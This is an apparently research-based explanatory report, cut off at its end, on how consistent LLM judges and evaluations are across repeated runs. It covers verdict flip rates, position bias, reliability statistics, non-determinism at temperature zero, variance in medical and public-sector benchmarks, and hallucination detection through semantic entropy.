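Most of the essay graders gave similar marks on every run. A judge that must choose between two answers can be much less consistent, because a small change in its assessment can reverse the verdict. To measure this, Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 comparisons fifty times each.

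The tasks included coding, creative writing, ethics and factual knowledge. For each task, Yagubyan paired an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one of similar quality from GPT-4o. The judge could pick A, B or a tie. It also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, in a further fifty trials per answer. The temperature was 1, the default.

### How often the verdicts changed

Yagubyan defines a question's flip rate as the share of trials in which the verdict differs from the most common one for that question. If the judge chooses A in 43 of 50 trials, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

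Many researchers instead count an item as flipped if its verdict changes even once. By that definition, 18 of the 29 questions (62%) flipped for GPT-4o-mini and 15 (52%) for GPT-4.1-mini in Yagubyan's question-by-question results. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, the chance that two single runs disagree is 2f(1 − f), which averages about 18% over the questions for each judge. Yagubyan's estimate that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun is therefore a little low.

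The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. Each judge had eight questions with flip rates above 20%, but the median rates were only 4% and 6%. The worst case was a reasoning question on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in just 44% of trials. These rates would probably be lower for answers that differed more in quality. The judges' own scores for the paired answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which suggests the answers were close in quality. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was not a tie on any question.

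The two judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 21 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. Based on their overall verdict counts, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and κ is 0.51. Some of their disagreements persisted across repeated trials. On one difficult question, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 trials and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45 of 50, so running more trials would not make them agree.

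Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten questions, with twenty trials per prompt for each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%). Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but only the second told the judge to think step by step before answering. Unlike Yorke, Yagubyan also did not subtract run-to-run variation, so the 25% probably overstates the effect of wording alone.

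### How many trials settle a verdict

To find out how many trials a reliable majority needs, Yagubyan drew K trials at random from the fifty and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all fifty, repeating this 500 times for each K. On average, a single trial matched 86.6% of the time. It took three trials to reach a 90% match rate and eleven to reach 95%.

The shape of the curve follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose that a question has two possible verdicts and that each independent trial gives the more common one with probability p. For an odd number of trials K, the chance that the majority is the more common verdict is

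P(K) = Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (K + 1)/2 to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of K. The formula gives these probabilities for three flip rates:

| Flip rate (1 − p) | 1 trial | 3 trials | 11 trials | 51 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 24% | 76% | 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 46% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini's median question had a flip rate of 4%, and its two least stable questions had rates of 46%. At 46%, a majority vote would need about 420 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's more frequent verdict. Yagubyan's average of eleven trials therefore combines questions that need only one trial with others that need more than fifty.

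Yagubyan's abstract says that high-variance questions need 15 trials to recover the fifty-trial verdict 95% of the time, but the detailed results contradict this. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, 15 trials recovered that verdict only 90% of the time, averaged over the two judges, and reaching 95% took more than fifty trials. Yagubyan also suggests a plan that uses fewer trials overall, which is to run five to ten on every question and then twenty to fifty on those that remain close.

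The curve measures how well a few trials predict the judge's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong. Yagubyan calls minority verdicts "incorrect" when estimating the noise in a benchmark, but had no human verdicts on these pairs to check them against. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with reference verdicts on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes answers designed to fool judges. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Votes on the same pair tended to be right or wrong together, with an error correlation above 0.94 for the Qwen judges, so extra votes improved accuracy only slightly.

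### Why a majority vote can preserve position bias

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If the order stays the same, the preference recurs on every trial, and taking a majority vote amplifies it. For example, if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers on 80% of calls, a majority vote of eleven calls would pick it about 99% of the time.

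Yagubyan reports such a bias in GPT-4o-mini, which favoured A on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024), while GPT-4.1-mini's 17 of 29 could easily be chance. However, Response A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The labels are also ambiguous. Yagubyan says that A was the answer shown first and that the order was random. If both are true, a judge that always preferred the same answer would have chosen A in some trials and B in others. GPT-4o-mini chose A in all fifty trials on ten questions, so either it ignored the content of those answers or the label A stayed with the same answer wherever it appeared.

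Studies that compare verdicts in both orders give clearer evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Yet across both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when ties were not allowed, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges.

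The usual remedy for position bias is to make half the calls with the answers in each order. If the two answers are equally good, the judge's preference for one position then gives each the same number of votes on average. This does not help with a judge that always picks the first answer, because its votes would split evenly regardless of the answers' quality.

### Steady on one criterion, erratic on another

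Yagubyan's judges differed in which kinds of task they were unstable on. GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate was 39% on coding and 0% on ethics, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22% on coding and 27% on ethics. These figures are rough because each category had only two or three questions, but larger studies have also found that a judge's stability depends on what it is judging.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on several benchmarks. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

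α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbots' conversations, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons. By contrast, the sixteen judges that Norman and colleagues retested on MT-Bench, which included newer models and ran at temperature zero, averaged 0.943, so the benchmark does not always produce low alphas.

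Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. DeepSeek and Qwen were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency.

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found a similar contrast in numerical scores. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rated answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten runs, completeness scores varied most and relevance scores usually varied least. Setting the temperature to zero removed nearly all the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it for the GPT models, but barely reduced it for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at temperature zero than at temperature one. Some outputs broke the required format and produced invalid scores, so part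 of the variation may come from the software that read them.

The way a model chooses words explains how one judge can be both steady and erratic. The model gives each possible next word a number, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. If only two verdicts are possible and their logits differ by Δ, the favoured verdict has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 4 gives the favoured verdict a probability of 98%, but a gap of 0.2 gives it only 55%. The same model at the same temperature will therefore repeat itself on one criterion and waver on another if the gap is large for the first and small for the second. When the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, chance differences in the reasoning can also change the gap.

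A vague criterion can produce a small gap. A completeness score, for example, depends on what the model counts as a complete answer. In one of Lau's cases, the chatbot explained that it could not supply a requested diagram. Gemini rated the answer fully complete for explaining the limitation, while a GPT-4 model gave it 0.5 for suggesting no alternatives. Here two models disagreed, but a single model that gives both readings similar weight could switch between them from run to run.

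### How the choice of statistic changes the result

Alpha can be low on a criterion even when the scores changed little. If nearly all the summaries are fluent and score 5, chance agreement is very high, and a few changes can bring alpha close to zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier illustrate this with two raters who each give one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. This effect might explain some of the models' poor results on fluency.

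The choice of statistic can also change how consistent a model looks. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 122 summaries of patient cases written by medical students, five times each at temperature zero. The models used six criteria, four scored 0, 1 or 2 and two scored 0 or 1. With a plain prompt, Mistral 7B, the smallest model, had an intraclass correlation of 0.88, which looks excellent, and a Fleiss κ of 0.32, which looks poor.

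The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of k runs takes the same form as Sunkavalli's dependability coefficient:

ICC = B / (B + W/k)

Here B is the variance between the items' true average scores and W is the variance between runs of the same item. Stadler and colleagues report the ICC for k = 5. An ICC of 0.88 for an average of five runs corresponds to only 0.59 for one run, so much of the apparent reliability comes from averaging. Fleiss κ, which extends κ to more than two sets of ratings, measures agreement between individual runs. It counts only exact matches as agreement, so a change from 1 to 2 counts the same as a change from 0 to 2, while the ICC gives the smaller change less weight.

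The two statistics can be far apart. For example, on each run a hypothetical judge might give a weak summary 0 or 1 with equal probability and a strong one 1 or 2 with equal probability.

| Summaries rated | Exact agreement between two runs | Fleiss κ | ICC, one run | ICC, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half weak, half strong | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| All strong | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

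In the first row, ICC is high because the average of five runs separates weak summaries from strong ones fairly well, but κ is low because two runs often put the same summary in different categories. In the second row, the judge is just as noisy, but the summaries no longer differ, so all the variation is noise and both coefficients fall to zero.

The same effect lowers the ICCs in Yagubyan's study, which were 0.58 and 0.77 for single scores. Yagubyan describes GPT-4o-mini's figure as poor to moderate, but repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points out of 10. The ICCs were low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores above 9. If the answers' true quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.92.

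Stadler and colleagues suggest instead that the gap between ICC and κ may arise because the models' scales are offset from the experts' scale. But both coefficients measure a model's agreement only with itself, so such an offset cannot explain the gap.

A gap between percentage agreement and κ can also have causes other than chance correction. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a κ of only 0.511. They attribute the drop to chance agreement of about one third, but that would only lower κ to about 0.77. One likely cause of the remaining drop is that their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

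### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero made Yagubyan's judges more consistent but did not remove the variation. Over ten trials per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave more than one verdict on seven questions, and its verdicts on one of these split evenly. The essay graders also became more repeatable at temperature zero, though most still varied a little.

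In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured this problem before its cause was well understood. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. When the prompt included examples, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for half the college mathematics questions, but it never produced identical text in all ten. When Atil and colleagues ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on their own computers without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical. They suspected that these optimisations, which include processing several users' requests together, caused the variation.

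The variation between runs comes mainly from how the server groups requests into batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes how they are rounded. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A common earlier explanation was that the many processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed in 2025 that this was not the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one chip gave exactly the same result.

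Once rounding has changed one word, everything after it can differ, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or fragments of words). They then gave the physicist's birthplace, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the software's arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all thousand answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the new routines increased the time for a thousand short requests from 26 seconds to 42.

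Researchers have developed several faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server compute normally, then checks the output and redoes any part that differs from a fixed reference calculation. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant by filling empty places with padding. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape of the calculation only for requests that need a repeatable answer. One version was more than twice as fast as vLLM, a widely used server program, running with order-preserving routines. With ordinary batching, only 52.59% of outputs agreed when the other requests in the batch changed.

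Fixing the batch shape does not always make results repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the stored results of earlier calculations can also change what the arithmetic routines receive. Qi and colleagues found that one routine on Nvidia's H100 chip gave varying results even when the server handled a single request at a time. In one case, a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which changed the next word.

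People who run their own models can get repeatable outputs, but BlockLock's guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot control these conditions, and some cannot set the temperature either.

Making an output repeatable can slightly reduce accuracy. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling on a test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, the three models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Taking a majority vote of three sampled runs instead raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

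Variation between runs does not always mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so the differing answers about his birthplace were both correct. Methods that look for false answers by measuring the spread, or entropy, of repeated answers must therefore distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning. A judge whose verdicts change can also be more accurate than one whose verdicts stay the same. With the plain prompt in the study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave essentially the same ratings on every run and matched the experts' ratings 59% of the time. Mistral Large was less consistent, with a Fleiss κ of 0.66, but matched the experts 76% of the time.

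## Medication reviews and public-service answers: finding which component varies

In the essay-grading and pairwise experiments, the judge scored the same text on every run, so any change in the score came from the judge. Many evaluations instead test a language model that writes a new answer each time. A score can then change because the tested model wrote something different, the judge scored the same text differently, or the evaluator switched judges. Repeating one step while keeping the others fixed separates these causes.

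| What the evaluator repeats | What stays fixed | What the spread of scores contains |
|---|---|---|
| The system writes a new output, and the judge scores it once | Input and judge | System variation plus judge noise |
| The judge scores the same output again | Output and judge | Judge noise |
| Other judges score the same output | Output | Differences between judges plus judge noise |

Judge noise enters all three experiments, so an evaluator needs the second one to interpret the other two. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the evaluator can subtract the variance of the judge noise from the total variance, but cannot do the same with standard deviations.

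### Ten reviews of each patient

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two experiments on a system that checks patients' medicines. The system was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, working from a single prompt without access to reference sources. It read a patient's coded health record in date order and returned a yes-or-no flag for whether the patient needed an intervention, a list of safety issues and a proposed intervention.

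The team drew 300 patients from a test set of 200,000 in Cheshire and Merseyside. A hundred had records that matched a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta-blocker given to someone with asthma. Another hundred had no match but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity. The last hundred also had no match, and the system had flagged half of them. The team removed 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. Complicated cases are therefore far more common in the sample than in the general population.

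One clinician reviewed one output per patient and decided that 206 patients needed an intervention and 71 did not. The system had flagged all 206, along with 12 of the 71. Its output was fully correct for only 130 patients (46.9%), because it often found the wrong issues or proposed the wrong remedy.

The clinician could not mark thousands of repeated outputs by hand, so the team automated the scoring. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, turned the clinician's comments into reference lists of issues and interventions, and an LLM judge matched each new output to the lists. An output scores 1 if it and the reference both find no issue, and 0 if only one of them does. If both find issues, the score is the average of two F1 values, one for issues and one for interventions:

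F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the system's items that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference items that the system found. If the reference lists two issues and the system lists three, one of which matches, P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a patient's scores averaged 0.192. A patient's best and worst runs differed by 0.554 on average, more than half the scale. When the scorer was repeated, the standard deviation averaged 0.041, with a median of zero. Normand and colleagues give little detail about how they repeated the scoring, but the comparison makes sense only if the scorer graded the same outputs each time.

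The paper reports a ratio of 5.04 between the two standard deviations, but 0.192 divided by 0.041 is about 4.7, and rounding cannot explain the difference. A different set of patients or method of averaging might. The breakdown of the system's variability covers 190 patients and the scorer's covers 200, and the paper does not explain why either number differs from 277. The scorer was much steadier than the system by either ratio.

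Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 0.0369 and 0.0017, so the scorer contributed about 5% of the variance between runs. Subtracting its share lowers the system's standard deviation only from 0.192 to 0.188. This estimate is rough because squaring an average standard deviation understates the average variance, probably more so for the scorer, whose noise was mostly confined to a minority of patients.

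The estimate shows which step is worth repeating. Write A for the variance between outputs and J for the variance of the judge's noise. If the system writes R outputs and the judge scores each one G times, the variance of the average is

A/R + J/(RG)

With these figures, scoring one output ten times leaves a standard deviation of 0.188, while scoring ten outputs once each reduces it to 0.061.

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested how well three AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each product answered 120 questions three times, and a fixed panel of three LLM judges graded each set of answers three times. A product's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. These numbers are small because each accuracy figure combines 5,414 checks,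 so most changes in individual answers cancel out.

A steady scorer may still be too severe or too lenient. Normand and colleagues converted the clinician's grades into scores from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. The automated scores for the same system averaged 0.459. The two formulas differ, and the clinician graded different runs with the system's answers in view, so the scorer may not be the cause of the gap, and repeating it could not show whether it is.

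### Whether the clinical errors repeated

The study does not show whether the system made the same clinical mistake about the same patient on every run, because the clinician graded only one output per patient. The automated scores do not show this either. If a patient has two issues and the system finds only the first on one run and only the second on the next, its F1 for issues is 0.67 both times, although it missed a different issue each time. To test for recurrence, someone would need to label the errors in several outputs for each patient and count how often each error returned.

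Some errors recurred across patients. The system often mistook two prescriptions that together made up the intended dose for an accidental duplicate, even though its prompt explained that doctors commonly prescribe this way. That suggests a steady tendency. In three other cases it misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, once as containing clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. The model may have been guessing, or something in each record may have led it to a particular wrong answer. Rerunning the three records would help distinguish these explanations.

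In the repeat runs, the yes-or-no flag was more stable for patients whom the system had flagged at first. It flagged them again on 96.4% of later runs, while patients it had not flagged stayed unflagged on only 62.9%. Normand and colleagues used these rates to estimate how much access to the system's answers had swayed the clinician. They calculated that the system's inconsistency should limit its agreement with the clinician to 87.8%, but the observed agreement was 95.7%. They attribute at least the 7.9-point difference to the clinician's exposure to the answers.

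The calculation applies the 62.9% rate to all 71 patients without an issue, although the system had initially flagged 12 of them. Correcting this lowers the expected agreement to about 85%. If the later runs worked like the first, about as many patients should lose a flag as gain one, but the published rates imply that about 8 of the 218 flagged patients would lose a flag and about 22 of the 59 unflagged patients would gain one. Either the rates come from a different mix of patients or the later runs flagged patients more readily. If the later runs did flag more readily, part of the gap in agreement would reflect a shift in the system's threshold instead of the clinician's exposure to its answers.

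### Three judges for German public-service texts

The medication study used one judge model, so it does not show how much the scores would change with another. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured this for a benchmark of 39 language models intended for the German public sector. The models summarise documents, answer questions and extract topics in German. GPT-4o mini judges several aspects of the results, including faithfulness (whether the source text supports an answer) and noise sensitivity (errors that an answer picks up from the supplied text).

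In the test of judge noise, GPT-4o mini scored 200 instances per task ten times each at temperature zero. In the comparison of judges, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored 200 outputs for every metric. Each of the three wrote 40 of these outputs, and other models wrote the remaining 80. The table shows the metrics with the smallest and largest spreads.

| Metric | Standard deviation, one judge repeated | Standard deviation across three judges | Krippendorff's alpha across judges | Average rank correlation between judges |
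|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.054 | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.430 |

The standard deviation between judges is two to four times the standard deviation within a judge, and the variances differ by factors of about 5 and 17. Dalerci and colleagues mistakenly describe the smaller ratios as ratios of variances. They conclude that the judges differ systematically and not by chance.

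They repeated only GPT-4o mini, which weakens this argument because the other two judges may be noisier. For noise to explain the whole spread, Llama and Mistral would need run-to-run standard deviations of about 0.12 on faithfulness and 0.27 on noise sensitivity, roughly three and five times GPT-4o mini's. The most and least steady of Sunkavalli's twelve essay graders differed by a factor of only about 2.4, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

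A systematic difference between two judges could be a uniform offset, steady disagreement about particular answers, or both. On faithfulness, Mistral's average score was 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.823. Dalerci and colleagues describe this 0.075 difference as consistent across samples, but two averages can't show that. The judges' averages would differ by the same amount if they agreed on nine answers out of ten and differed by 0.75 on the tenth.

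The averages allow a rough estimate of how much uniform offsets could explain. If these two are the highest and lowest of the three judges' averages, uniform offsets would produce a standard deviation across judges of at most 0.043, or a variance of about 0.002. The observed variance is 0.010. Noise at GPT-4o mini's level would account for another 0.002, and disagreement about particular answers would account for the remaining 0.006, about three fifths.

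The rank correlations support the same conclusion. Uniform offsets don't affect them, yet they are almost as low as the alphas, so the judges must also rank the answers differently, although some of that difference comes from noise in the scores.

GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the samples, which suggests that it was usually the strictest judge. The figure depends on how the analysis counted ties, which may be common when average scores are this high. When Dalerci and colleagues read the answers on which the judges disagreed most, they found that the judges applied different criteria. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted links that the source only implied.

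Such a difference in criteria would make one judge stricter, but not by the same amount on every answer. The two judges' scores would match on answers stated outright in the source and differ on those that require an inference. Adding a constant to GPT-4o mini's scores would then raise them too much for the first group and too little for the second.

Having all three judges score the same answers repeatedly, as Sunkavalli did with the essay graders, would have separated these effects without requiring more scorings. GPT-4o mini's ten repeats took 2,000 scorings per metric for each task, whereas three judges scoring 200 answers three times each would take 1,800.

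### When judges disagree about the text

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) separates the sources of variance, which MÖVE does not. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from uniform offsets between models, and 32.2% from models responding differently to particular transcripts. This last share may include some run-to-run variation, even though the temperature was zero, because the analysis does not measure that variation separately.

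Agreed differences between transcripts made up 74% of the variance for sentiment, but only 4% when the models had to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected this explicit rule to produce the most agreement, but it produced the least.

When one judge scores every system, as GPT-4o mini does in MÖVE, a uniform offset does not change the order of the leaderboard, but an offset that varies by system can. In *CyclicJudge*, five models answered the MT-Bench questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were 1.14 points below the panel's average for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.23 below for those from GPT-5.2. Three different models came first, depending on the judge.

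Even when a scorer gives the same answer the same score on every run, it can be unclear whether the answers or the scoring differ. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed a sentiment classifier's scores for 12,933 answers about 20 brands, covering eight languages, three AI services and 15 prompts. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for 1.5%, but the language share fell to 5.1% when English was excluded. English answers received 591 of the 668 negative scores.

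The classifier was trained on tweets in eight languages, of which only English was in the study. The English answers may have been more negative, or the classifier may have scored English differently. Scoring the same text again would not show which, because a fixed classifier returns the same result. To tell the two apart, Żatuchin proposes that several people label a sample in each language without seeing the classifier's scores. The residual, 69% of the variance, combines run noise with interactions, such as a brand's answers being more positive in one language than another. The first version of the paper, *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, estimated how best to divide a budget between repeats, prompts, services and languages, but Żatuchin has withdrawn those estimates.

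## False answers that vary and false answers that repeat

Normand and colleagues could not tell whether their medication system repeated its clinical mistakes. Short factual questions are easier to study because a researcher can ask the same one many times and check each answer against a known fact.

Most people who question a language model have no known fact to check the answer against, so developers want a warning sign that needs no reference. A popular candidate is disagreement between repeated answers. When a model has firmly learned one answer, that answer has nearly all the probability and repeated samples agree; otherwise, several plausible answers share the probability and the samples differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib.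 Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

The weakness of this reasoning is that a model can also learn a falsehood firmly. Repeated samples will then agree on it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing the texts directly would find disagreement almost everywhere, because even "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature*, deals with this in four steps:

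1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide this.
3. Give each group a probability p by adding up the probabilities of its answers. If the provider does not reveal probabilities, use the group's share of the samples.
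4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether the answer is true or false, because the formula contains no reference value.

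Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698.

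The grouping step can wrongly split one answer into two or merge two different answers into one. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method counted two meanings and reported uncertainty. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a case in which the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of which organ encephalitis inflames.

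Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and falsehoods learned from erroneous training data. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

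Farquhar and colleagues also concluded that confabulations were a principal category of error. They inferred this because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on labelled answers, even though such a classifier can in principle detect other kinds of error too. But they had withheld the source passages that accompany some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, so the mix of errors in their tests may not match the mix in ordinary use.

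### Wrong answers that never change

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that semantic entropy leaves out. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and fifteen more at 0.5. If all sixteen answers were wrong and had the same meaning, they called the result a self-consistent error. If any differed in meaning, they called it an inconsistent error.

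Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the errors. These need not be errors on the same questions at every size, because a larger model may learn the right answer to one question and settle on a wrong answer to another that a smaller model had answered inconsistently.

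Fifteen matching answers also do not prove that a model would never give another. Suppose that each independent sample has a probability q of differing from the usual answer. The chance of fifteen matches is (1 − q)¹⁵, which equals 5% when q is about 18%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

At 95% confidence, the model could still give other answers on up to 18% of calls. The limit is 45% for five matching samples, 26% for ten and 6% for fifty. The answer at temperature zero does not lower the limit, because it is not a random draw.

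Temperature also affects the classification. If a question has two possible one-word answers and the wrong one has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, and raises the probability to 98.8%. Fifteen samples would all be wrong 21% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 83% of the time at 0.5. Tan and colleagues, who used a lower temperature, therefore classify some errors as self-consistent that would vary under Farquhar and colleagues' settings.

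### Why the usual detectors miss them

Tan and colleagues tested several ways of detecting errors on sets where the wrong answers were all self-consistent and on sets where they were all inconsistent. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two collections of questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The probes were trained on one collection and tested on the other.

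| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls the most, but the definition of the test set nearly guarantees this. Self-consistent errors are errors whose samples all agree, so their entropy should be zero, and no right answer can have less. If 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy, those comparisons are ties and count as half, while the rest count as zero, so the AUROC is 0.40. It can rise above 0.5 only because the detector drew ten new samples, which sometimes differed when the original fifteen had not.

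The results for the other detectors also fell, which is more informative because those methods do not compare samples. A repeated wrong answer tends to have a high probability, like a right one, and the two are harder to tell apart even from the activations.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to give the question and answer to a second model and train another probe on its activations. A weight λ combines the two:

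score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose this approach because different models rarely made the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

The second model's size seems to matter a lot. On the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions, a probe of its own activations reached 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The best λ was 0.85 for the large Llama and 1 for Qwen2.5-72B, which gives the original model's probe no weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a stronger second model, so the method would be of little help to someone who already uses the strongest one available. It also needs labelled answers for training and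 access to the second model's activations.

### How often newer models repeat their errors

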